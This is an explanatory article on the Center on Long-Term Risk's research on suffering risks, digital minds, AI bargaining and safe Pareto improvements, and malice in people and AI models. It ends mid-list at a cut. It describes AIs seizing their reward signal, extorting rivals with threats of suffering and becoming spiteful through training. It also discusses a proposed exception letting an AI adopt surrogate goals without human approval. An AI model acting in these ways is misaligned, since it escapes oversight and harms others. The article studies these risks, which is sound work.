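# The Center on Long-Term Risk and its agenda for reducing suffering risks from advanced AI

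## Suffering risks and digital minds: the first priorities, 2013 to 2019

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and how to prevent it. Volunteers founded it in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, and it had no expenses that year, according to CLR's *Transparency* page. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The institute took its present name in March 2020 and became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021.

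CLR's work is part of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists focus on preventing human extinction, but CLR's researchers worry more about futures in which humanity, or the machines it builds, survives and spreads, causing great numbers of beings to live in misery. They expect such futures to come about mainly through transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more.

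### What counts as a suffering risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea of suffering risks, or s-risks, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credit Brian Tomasik, one of the institute's earliest authors, with essentially coining the term three years earlier. Their original definition, which CLR's *Research* page still quotes in an entry from 2017, covered events that would cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The version of the essay last edited in August 2019 defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that people's actions can affect.

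The revision replaced a fixed threshold with one that depends on how much suffering the future is expected to contain. Oddly, an event can therefore stop being an s-risk even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Suppose an event would cause a million units of suffering, and the expected total for the future is also about a million. The event is an s-risk. If researchers then discover a one-in-a-hundred chance of a different catastrophe a billion times larger, the expected total rises so much that the first event no longer qualifies. This may be acceptable for an organization choosing where to spend its effort, since the larger catastrophe now deserves the attention, but it is less satisfying as a description of what makes an outcome terrible.

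An s-risk need not involve extinction, or even a future that is bad on the whole. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk even though nobody has gone extinct and the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. Conversely, a painless end to all life would be extinction without any added suffering. Many people would call the future in Althaus and Gloor's example a triumph, and CLR has since described its target more narrowly. In its 2023 appeal to donors, CLR wrote of scenarios in which "a significant fraction of future sentient beings" are locked into intense misery. The earlier example would hardly fit that description, since only about one being in ten billion is unhappy.

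Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, sorts the causes of s-risks into incidental ones, where suffering is a by-product of some large project; agential ones, where powerful beings inflict it on purpose; and natural ones, which need no agent. CLR's later work divides deliberate harm into harm from conflict and harm from malice. The routes that matter for its work on AI are therefore accident, conflict and malevolence. Suffering would be accidental if an AI ran its factories on programs capable of pain. Conflict might lead one AI to threaten mass suffering to extort another. As an example of malevolence, Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest vast online games with sentient computer-controlled characters that exist only for players to hurt.

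### The case for priority

The argument that s-risks deserve special attention starts from the number of minds that could exist in the future. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and other work suggesting that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in agony, that would be 10¹⁶ beings, more than a million times today's human population.

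The scale of possible suffering proves little if its chance is negligible. Althaus and Gloor respond that many different paths lead to astronomical suffering, and only one has to come true. If ten paths each had a 2 percent chance and were independent, the combined chance would be about 18 percent. The actual paths are not independent, because several require that software can suffer, and all of those fail if it cannot. Althaus and Gloor, as well as Sotala and Gloor, also offer historical evidence, which is firmer but less direct. Evolution does not optimize for welfare, and it produced a great deal of misery among wild animals. Technical progress brought factory farming, and people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food worldwide in 2012.

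Althaus and Gloor concede that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps much more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in private. The ratio matters because of what they call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness it takes, on a person's values, to make up for a given amount of suffering. If the expected ratio is a hundred to one, someone whose exchange rate is ten should welcome efforts to prevent extinction, while someone whose rate is a thousand should not, at least on this arithmetic.

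Sotala and Gloor discuss a reason for more optimism offered by the researcher Carl Shulman. Advanced civilizations might build computers designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Those machines could account for most of the pleasure and suffering that exists, and even a weak general preference for kindness would then tip the balance toward happiness. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely. They add that the same machines could be used for extortion, which makes astronomical suffering within an otherwise happy future more likely.

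The remaining steps concern what people can do. Avoiding the worst outcomes might require much less than achieving a flourishing future, which needs many things to go right at once. Althaus and Gloor also wrote that CLR was the only organization with s-risks as its main focus, and they expected easy early gains in such a neglected field. They attributed part of the neglect to psychology, since thinking about mass suffering is demoralizing, unlike working toward utopia. That may well be true, but the field could also be neglected because others looked at the problem and found nothing useful to do.

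### The moral premise and its critics

In its *About us* values statement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". This view belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. The most uncompromising of these is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart made the classic objection that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world, violently if necessary, because doing so would cause far less suffering than it prevented.

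In 2013, Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* extended the criticism to milder views, including those on which happiness counts but suffering counts for more. Ord considers a case in which every person wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, and all of them would be better off. A theory that weighs suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness must forbid the trade, which leaves everyone worse off. Ord also argues against views on which no amount of happiness can compensate for some agony. He imagines a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no step makes an infinite difference, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it.

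Simon Knutsson (2016), a philosopher who works on suffering-focused ethics, replied that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats and without pointing readers to publications that dispute them. He considers the essay a poor place to learn about the subject. Andreas Mogensen, who is outside CLR, gives a more constructive answer in *The weight of suffering* (2022). He uses premises that many people would accept to derive the view that some suffering is beyond compensation. One premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives only just not worth living. Another is that enough lives not worth living, however mildly bad, outweigh any addition of good lives. Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the ranking is transitive, and that it does not depend on people the choice does not affect.

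The proof has two stages:

1. Suppose a single tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of mildly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* mildly bad ones, three as good as 3*k*, and so on, until the first premise fails. So even one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.
2. Take any population and add as many wonderful lives as you like. By the second premise, some number *n* of mildly bad lives would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than those *n* lives, so adding it in their place also makes the change one for the worse. No quantity of happy lives can compensate for it.

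Ord's case of the universally welcome trade is no objection to this version, because Mogensen compares whole lives, and a person who suffers a little for a greater joy has a better life. Ord's chain does apply, because the first premise already contains the kind of jump between agony and mild suffering that Ord finds incredible. Someone persuaded by the chain will reject that premise. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it appears to favor extinction, since future generations will almost certainly include some tortured lives. He softens this by noting that the threshold might lie so low that nobody will ever reach it, and that ranking outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone should do.

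CLR's own reply is closer to the second of these. It tries to reduce suffering within what it calls "commonsensical value pluralism" and with a strong focus on cooperation. Althaus and Gloor urge people who share their priorities to complement the efforts of those who want humanity to survive and spread, rather than fight them. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. This approach avoids the world-destroying conclusion in practice, but it does not settle how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. It also leaves the hard cases open, because measures against one risk may increase another, as Knutsson (2025) observes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

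CLR's program depends only partly on the disputed premise. Ord himself finds it "perfectly reasonable" to value happiness and suffering equally and still believe that relieving suffering is often more effective. Someone with that view could support work on s-risks because it is neglected and perhaps tractable. The stronger claim, that preventing s-risks should take priority over preventing extinction, requires either the moral asymmetry or a rather pessimistic forecast.

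### Digital minds

Many of the numbers above assume that minds can exist in computers. CLR's early authors took this possibility seriously well before AI systems could hold a conversation. They used "digital mind" to mean a computer system that has or might have experiences that matter morally.

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik 2014) considers software that already existed. A reinforcement-learning program chooses an action based on its current state, moves to a new state and sometimes receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its behaviour to collect the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's dopamine system does something very similar. Tomasik argues that sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind performs and how complex they are. He also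 argues that these operations are central to an animal's welfare and that reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of them. He concludes that the programs deserve a "very small but nonzero" degree of moral consideration.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Tomasik describes a trivial program that reads a variable called "mood" and then prints "smile" or "cry". It monitors its own internal state, which some theories treat as the mark of consciousness, yet he would not call it appreciably conscious. A robot that broadcasts its most surprising reward signal to the rest of its system, and so fits the outline of another leading theory, strikes him as marginally sentient. He sees no point between such devices and a human brain where sentience switches on, just as no unconscious animal parents gave birth to a fully conscious child. He considers the objection that gradual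 change in the parts can produce an abrupt change in the whole, as when water freezes, but finds it implausible given the continuum of animal brains. As a fallback, he argues that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to its presence in these programs. That is hard to deny, but without a number, the probability gives little guidance on how much to do about it.

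Sotala and Gloor extended this worry to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such a system might build many worker programs. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and if it is also the simplest way to guide a worker program, an AI with no concern for suffering would have no reason to avoid using it. The workers might not have any pleasures to offset the pain. On one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and help build skills and friendships over time. A controlling AI might have a use only for the negative emotions. All this is conjecture. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, admits that it is unclear whether the workers would perform best if they suffered, and an engineer would not necessarily choose the same solution as evolution.

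Simulations are another possible source of suffering. To study human psychology, an AI might create simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, put them through experiments and delete them, a possibility that Bostrom calls "mind crime". To estimate how common alien civilizations are, it might rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals. Even an AI with good intentions might cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that seeks the greatest total happiness and accepts Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that space colonization is delayed. Such an AI might use suffering workers if they could build its spacecraft sooner.

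Whether any of this could happen depends on what suffering requires. If simple algorithms are enough, an indifferent AI could create huge numbers of sufferers without intending to. Sufferers may be rare if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed. Sotala and Gloor therefore called for research into the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering.

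### Fail-safe design

In his 2016 report, Gloor turned these scenarios into a proposal for AI safety. Most safety researchers work on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. Gloor, who credits Tomasik with the central idea, pointed out that failures of alignment differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. He wanted some researchers to work on making failure less terrible. The report's original subtitle suggested that such "fail-safe" measures might be the institute's "top intervention".

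Gloor suspected that an AI designed to protect a single paperclip could be worse than the stock example of a runaway AI, which turns everything into paperclips. The paperclip maker would spend nearly all its resources on objects that feel nothing, while the other AI would have little direct use for the same galaxies, leaving room for simulations and other computations that might contain suffering minds. He applied the point to reinforcement learners, which might seize control of their own reward signal and then need only to guard it. He thought this could make safety work on them especially valuable.

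He also worried about near misses, in which an AI has almost the right values. Such an AI might fill the universe with human-like creatures in conditions that a programming error had made wretched, whereas an AI with nothing like human values would have no special interest in sentient beings. In the simplest case, a reversed sign causes an AI built to maximize a measure of what humans value to minimize it instead. Sotala and Gloor report the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that designers never give an AI a complete representation of human values, so that no small error can make it pursue the things people most dread. If this reasoning is right, partial progress on alignment could in some cases increase the danger, and the order in which researchers solve problems matters.

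Gloor's most concrete proposal was a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. For laboratories that take few precautions, he suggested testing early systems on harmless "dummy" goals, in case one of them unexpectedly became very powerful. He acknowledged that people with different values would have to agree on the checks, that the backup would have to activate at the right moment, and that the research must not speed up dangerous AI. Sotala and Gloor added that if the backup goal was reducing suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to extort the system that held it. These proposals were sketches without a working design. A backup goal would still have to survive whatever made the main one fail, even if avoiding the worst is, as it intuitively seems, easier than achieving the best.

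### Digital minds after 2019

CLR turned its attention to conflict between AI systems in 2019 and to malicious traits in 2020. As of 2026, its values statement still includes concern for non-human animals and "potential artificial minds of the future". Neither of its two current research agendas studies whether AI systems are sentient. CLR describes one as work on malicious tendencies in language models and the other as work on bargaining between AI systems.

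The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has funded some work on a related question, how people regard animals and digital minds. On 20 December 2024 its *CLR Fund*, which makes grants to outside researchers, paid £18,000 for the final year of Ali Ladak's doctorate on the moral psychology of these beings. The fund published no reason for the grant. In the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, CLR writes of its own research that it is "primarily concerned with threat models involving the deliberate creation of suffering", but it does not present this focus as a reason for leaving the study of sentience to others.

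## Preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, 2019 to 2026

CLR began to focus on deliberately created suffering with Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton first posted it online as a series in December 2019, and the institute published it in January 2020. Accident, conflict and malevolence can all cause s-risks, but Clifton concentrated on conflict because extortion can lead to them so directly. Someone who wants concessions from an opponent will threaten whatever that opponent most wants to prevent. If the opponent cares about suffering, the threat will be to create it, and the threatener may follow through if bargaining fails.

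Clifton's questions fall into four groups. In the first, AI strategy and governance, he asked how the distribution of power after the arrival of transformative AI affects the risk of conflict. Research on international relations complicates the impression that a world with many powerful systems is riskier than a world with one. The second group, credibility and bargaining, covers how AI systems could prove to each other that they will keep their word, and which ways of bargaining stay peaceful. The third covers experiments with contemporary AI, including whether systems trained together learn to bargain as people do, and what changes when humans stay involved in the decisions. The fourth is decision theory, the study of how agents should choose.

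Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside CLR, reviewed the agenda and saw few plausible paths to s-risks. He thought an AI with no moral concern would have no obvious reason to want people to suffer rather than not exist, and he saw little reason to expect a malicious AI. He thought the most likely exceptions were conflict and threats that are carried out. He therefore thought the agenda made sense for people who consider s-risks morally far worse than extinction. For everyone else, he expected other technical safety research to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed a more likely problem and an easier one to work on.

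One reader replied that an intergalactic civilization spending 0.01 percent of its resources on simulations containing suffering would count as an s-risk under the original definition. Shah answered that he had meant the biggest s-risks, in which something optimizes for suffering on a wide scale. With that restriction, his review supports Clifton's choice to focus on conflict but has little bearing on accidental suffering.

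### Why capable AIs might still fight

In a series of posts in 2022, Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni addressed the objection that war is wasteful, so two very capable AIs should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. According to the summaries published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), they argued that capable AIs might fail to avoid conflict even when it is costly by their own standards. They also argued that a conflict that is terrible for humans might not be costly to the AIs, for example if an AI is spiteful and values the other side's losses. A simpler reason for conflict, given in a 2021 CLR post, is that one side may wrongly think the other is bluffing about a nuclear launch.

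Greater intelligence might correct some of an AI's mistaken beliefs, but it could also make it easier for the AI to lock itself into a position. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni observes that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others can verify will be carried out. For instance, an AI might hand a negotiation to another program whose instructions anyone can inspect and nobody can change. DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from lawsuits to negotiations over the settlement of space.

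Timing is part of the problem with such commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Verification takes time, so each may lock in its demand before seeing that the other has done the same. The demands then add up to 120 percent, and neither successor can back down. Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down invites large demands, so it may prefer an unconditional commitment.

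Some critics of the agenda think sufficiently clever agents would solve this by adopting a policy that makes threats against them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that such a policy deters only opponents who know about it before they commit to a threat, and an opponent may have already committed, expecting a different policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's main proposal for preventing conflict between AI systems is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. Suppose two countries would go to war over a territory if talks failed. They could agree to bargain exactly as before but replace the war with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the damage of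 war without reducing their chance of getting the territory.

In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni defines an SPI in terms of programs, meaning policies that may depend on the other party's policy. Let *p* be the list of programs the parties would originally use, one for each party, and let *f* be a transformation that turns it into a new list, *f*(*p*). Write *U*ᵢ for the payoff to party *i*. Then *f* is an SPI if

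*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every party *i* and every *p* in the set of programs under consideration.

The parties can therefore benefit without agreeing on what a fair division is. The main examples also leave everyone's demands unchanged. This matters because a party that lowered its demands would be easier to exploit, and raising them would make conflict more likely.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals. Caspar Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work at the institute in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal given to an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her with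 death threats. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

Surrogate goals are hard to implement. Bob must believe that Alice's values have changed, and once they have, she has a reason to hide it. He might also threaten her life and the sphere together. To discourage this, Baumann suggests a goal under which larger spheres are worse, so that a threatener who wants higher stakes will threaten to make a bigger one. The new threat must also be about as attractive to Bob as the old one. If it is less attractive, he may punish Alice for making the change, and if it is more attractive, she will face more extortion. In *Challenges to implementing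 surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a further obstacle, because the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is.

DiGiovanni's agenda gives a more precise condition for a case like Alice's. She should be just as likely to give in to a threat against the sphere as to an equally credible death threat that would be very slightly worse for Bob to carry out. Bob then does a little better by threatening the sphere and has almost no reason to change his demands. Alice does not need to change her values in general, as long as she can credibly adopt this way of responding to threats.

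Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2021. In their model, people delegate a game to representatives, such as AI systems, but cannot assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. Beforehand, the people can change which actions the representatives may take and which payoffs they pursue. Γ is the real game, Γˢ is the modified game, and Π is the unknown way the representatives play any game they are given. Γˢ is an SPI if Π(Γˢ) leaves everyone at least as well off as Π(Γ), whatever Π is.

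This is possible only if there are limits on how the representatives can behave. The theory typically assumes that they discard actions that are always worse than some alternative, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Suppose two countries tell their representatives to replace real weapons with paint guns, and to treat being hit by paint as they would have treated being shot. The game still has the same structure, so the representatives make the same demands and clash just as often, but nobody dies. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies what the parties can achieve with promises, such as not using certain actions, when others can detect a broken promise by watching the game.

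### Renegotiation and the price of cheaper conflict

Renegotiation is another kind of SPI. In DiGiovanni's example, A and B bargain over the values of a successor AI, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands 50 percent of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80 percent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

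If both sides use renegotiation programs, the programs make the same demands as before and fail to agree. Each program then proposes that the two sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, both programs carry them out. If either side had submitted an ordinary program, the other side's program would have followed its original strategy, including the doomsday device.

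Suppose, for example, that each side loses 100 if the device is used and 10 if they fight without it. Renegotiation then reduces each side's loss by 90 whenever bargaining fails, while A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80 percent.

However, a negotiator who expects conflict to do little damage may demand more, just as a driver with good insurance may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose that bargaining originally fails 5 percent of the time, but that both sides expect to renegotiate and raise their demands so much that bargaining fails 60 percent of the time.

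| Situation | Chance of conflict | Cost to each side | Expected loss to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No renegotiation | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Renegotiation, same demands | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Renegotiation, higher demands | 60% | 10 | 6 |

The expected loss has risen from 5 to 6, although each conflict is far less destructive. With these losses, renegotiation increases the expected loss once the chance of conflict exceeds 50 percent. This is consistent with the definition of an SPI, which compares outcomes for a given set of original programs, because the parties in the last row have chosen different programs.

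A party that foresees this may refuse to take part, so DiGiovanni looks for conditions on the original strategies that would reassure it. One such condition, participation independence, requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had stayed out of the SPI. If B demands 80 percent whether or not A renegotiates, A does not weaken its position by joining.

That condition alone does not exclude the last row of the table. An agent might demand 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. DiGiovanni calls the stricter requirement that also forbids this "foreknowledge independence." He is unsure whether SPIs need it. If they do, the order of decisions matters, because an AI that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands still has something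 to lose when someone threatens that goal.

### What the theory guarantees

An SPI helps everyone if everyone uses it, but each party must also want to use it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied when parties would want to in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Each player picks the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong. Much of game theory instead assumes an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do.

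Their running example is a meeting arranged by two AI assistants. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This can happen when each assistant insists on the slot its own user prefers, confident that the other will give way.

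The paper contains three main results:

1. If both players add renegotiation to their original programs, the change is an SPI.
2. Each player finds some renegotiation program at least as good as its original program, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
3. Under similar assumptions, players will use programs that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

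In the meeting example, each person is guaranteed a payoff of 1, the same as they would get from the third slot. In a dispute over resources, no party does worse than if it had conceded everything.

The last result is the most important because two willing players may propose different improvements. One might favor a lottery based on military strength and the other a coin toss, leaving them stuck again. To get around this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. A player can safely include a fallback that leaves its opponent no better off than if the opponent had conceded completely, since nobody gains by holding out for that. The method guarantees only this minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for some beliefs, players will not improve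 on it even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Players know the payoffs, can read each other's code perfectly and submit their programs independently. When two programs have the same expected payoff, they choose the one that is more willing to renegotiate. They also believe that nobody will respond to the offer of a fallback by bargaining harder. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with identifying a problem with this last assumption. The published program offers the fallback even to an opponent that has become more aggressive, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The theorem still follows from its premises, but this makes one of them less plausible. Making the offer conditional on good behavior appears to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed this formally.

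### Objections from inside the field

Oesterheld found what he calls a "justification gap" in the theory. In his model with Conitzer, an SPI is better for everyone than letting the representatives play the original game, but this doesn't establish why the original game should be the alternative. One of the parties might do better still under some third set of instructions, which the proof doesn't cover.

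Researchers have illustrated the problem with an example of bandits who rob caravans. If a caravan's guards commit to treating toy guns like real ones, the bandits may leave the real guns at home. Resisting would then be less dangerous, so the guards would want to do it more often. If the bandits foresee this, they will bring real guns after all. If each side believes it gets to commit first, guards who refuse to give in may face real guns, which is the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

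Oesterheld proposes separating the decisions, so that an agent adopts its surrogate goal first and only later considers other commitments. DiGiovanni and his coauthors instead looked for a transformation that helps whatever programs the parties start with, so that they need not defend a particular default. This fills the gap as originally stated, but they must then show that each party would choose to take part, which again depends on the disputed assumptions about beliefs.

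Vojta Kovařík, who has written a formal critique of surrogate goals, makes the related objection that it is unrealistic to study the adoption of a surrogate goal in isolation, because an agent that expects to have one will also make other decisions differently. Oesterheld replied that even if the conditions for SPIs are rarely met in practice, it is easy to construct simple and somewhat plausible scenarios in which SPIs make a large difference. DiGiovanni cites Kovařík's objection when discussing foreknowledge independence, in effect accepting it as a problem to solve.

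When the 2026 agenda appeared, Kovařík asked for a list of scenarios in which SPIs should help, supposing that most of the theory had been worked out. He said he had thought about SPIs a lot but had always prioritized other research because he could not find good enough ways to make progress. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios are important but was unsure what kind Kovařík wanted. The agenda includes plans for a library of scenarios, but these are about how AIs might lose the ability to use SPIs. Kovařík's request seems reasonable because the theory's examples still involve doomsday devices and platinum spheres. A good answer would also make it easier to argue for SPIs to AI companies.

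### Proposals to AI companies

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without any help from CLR. He worries about exceptions in which an early AI or its developers make a hasty commitment that permanently rules SPIs out. CLR therefore wants companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, to avoid premature bargaining commitments, and perhaps to include good material about SPIs in training data. It is not asking for demanding or far-reaching changes to how companies train their models.

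DiGiovanni gives an example of how a sensible rule could backfire. A developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, no one could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and he thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment. A company's safety staff might disagree, since the exception would apply only when nobody could check whether the AI was using it honestly.

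CLR began drafting policies for AI companies in 2025 and planned to turn them into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks" in 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It was also studying when attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them. In February 2026 it held a workshop on the proposals. Participants from outside CLR stressed the need to clear up conceptual confusion and to test models for unambiguously bad behavior, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The April agenda devotes much of its space to those two tasks, and its plan for companies is a "pitch" for keeping SPIs available.

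The researchers plan to evaluate models' behavior and reasoning. They will check whether models endorse commitments incompatible with SPIs, or fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. They will also test whether models can recognize an SPI from a definition, reason correctly about the other side's incentives and gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests are to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later to more elaborate simulated environments. The researchers also want to see whether simply giving a model material about SPIs improves its behavior.

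CLR has since published an initial report on how willing models are to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The accompanying guide, DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), covers the workflow, next steps and what should count as an unambiguous failure. CLR's summer update mentions the work but gives no failure rate. In the April agenda, DiGiovanni described the models of the time as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, but called this evidence anecdotal. He also expected clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he was unsure how much current models' behavior would reveal about future models.

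CLR has not reported that any AI company has adopted one of its proposals. Its summer update describes progress on SPIs as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Of the eight fellows who joined its 2026 summer program, one was working on SPIs and six on the personalities of language models. CLR also ran a four-week online course in August to find and train more people. DiGiovanni has since written *2027 SPI agenda plans*. According to CLR, he writes there that he intends to keep seeking advice from experts and would not be surprised if the priorities changed.

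## From malevolent leaders to malicious AI models, 2020 to 2026

CLR first studied malice in people and now studies it mainly in language models. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann asked how to keep people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao from gaining control of advanced technology. CLR funded Althaus's part.

Althaus and Baumann focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Psychopathy is a mix of callousness, impulsiveness and lack of guilt, and sadism is enjoyment of other people's pain. Mild forms are common, and the traits tend to go together. Althaus and Baumann use the word "malevolent" only for people who show at least some of the traits to a very high degree.

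It is hard to show that a dictator's personality caused the atrocities of his rule. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who killed millions, and that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than personality. But they note that Khrushchev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. They also argue that tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for political stability, while very few work on malevolence.

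Advanced technology could make malevolent leaders more dangerous by removing the limits on their power. Stalin's rule ended when he died, but a dictator who could upload his mind to a computer and command an obedient AI might rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him. Solving alignment would not prevent this, since the AI would be doing what its owner wanted. Malevolent leaders might also ignore warning signs while developing AI, or build systems that share their willingness to make threats and carry them out.

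### Screening people for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that a clever liar cannot cheat. Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires. A widely used psychopathy checklist counts impulsiveness as well as cruelty, but Althaus and Baumann most fear people who are cruel and self-controlled, and such people seldom come to the attention of therapists or courts. Former colleagues might give a better picture, unless the person being tested has charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, but researchers would probably have to develop them by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who avoid diagnosis.

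The tests could screen heads of government, chief executives and the people whose feedback guides the training of powerful AI. If malevolence is rare, even a good test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. About 50 of the 59 people it flags would not be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that errors are a problem, and warn that governments could use the tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

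Althaus and Baumann also favor political measures, such as reducing instability and polarization, though they think people have already found and adopted many of the best ones. Their most controversial suggestion is that if embryo selection for other traits begins, parents should also avoid embryos with extreme genetic scores for dark traits. They do not advocate genetic enhancement, and they think it is too early to campaign publicly for this kind of selection. A totalitarian state, for example, might use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

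These caveats leave few measures that anyone could adopt soon. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended" in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, citing a shortage of high-impact opportunities to work on it.

### How training could make an AI spiteful

Althaus and Baumann briefly suggested that AI systems could themselves become malevolent. Psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they were sometimes useful, and training might favor similar behavior for the same reason. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton developed this idea in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). They define a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is a common form of spite in humans.

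Spite makes conflict more attractive. Suppose each side would lose 10 units in a war. An agent that counts every unit its rival loses as half a unit of gain would see the war as a net loss of only 5. If it valued the rival's losses more than its own, it would welcome the war and have little reason to bargain.

Macé and his coauthors describe several ways in which training could produce such an agent:

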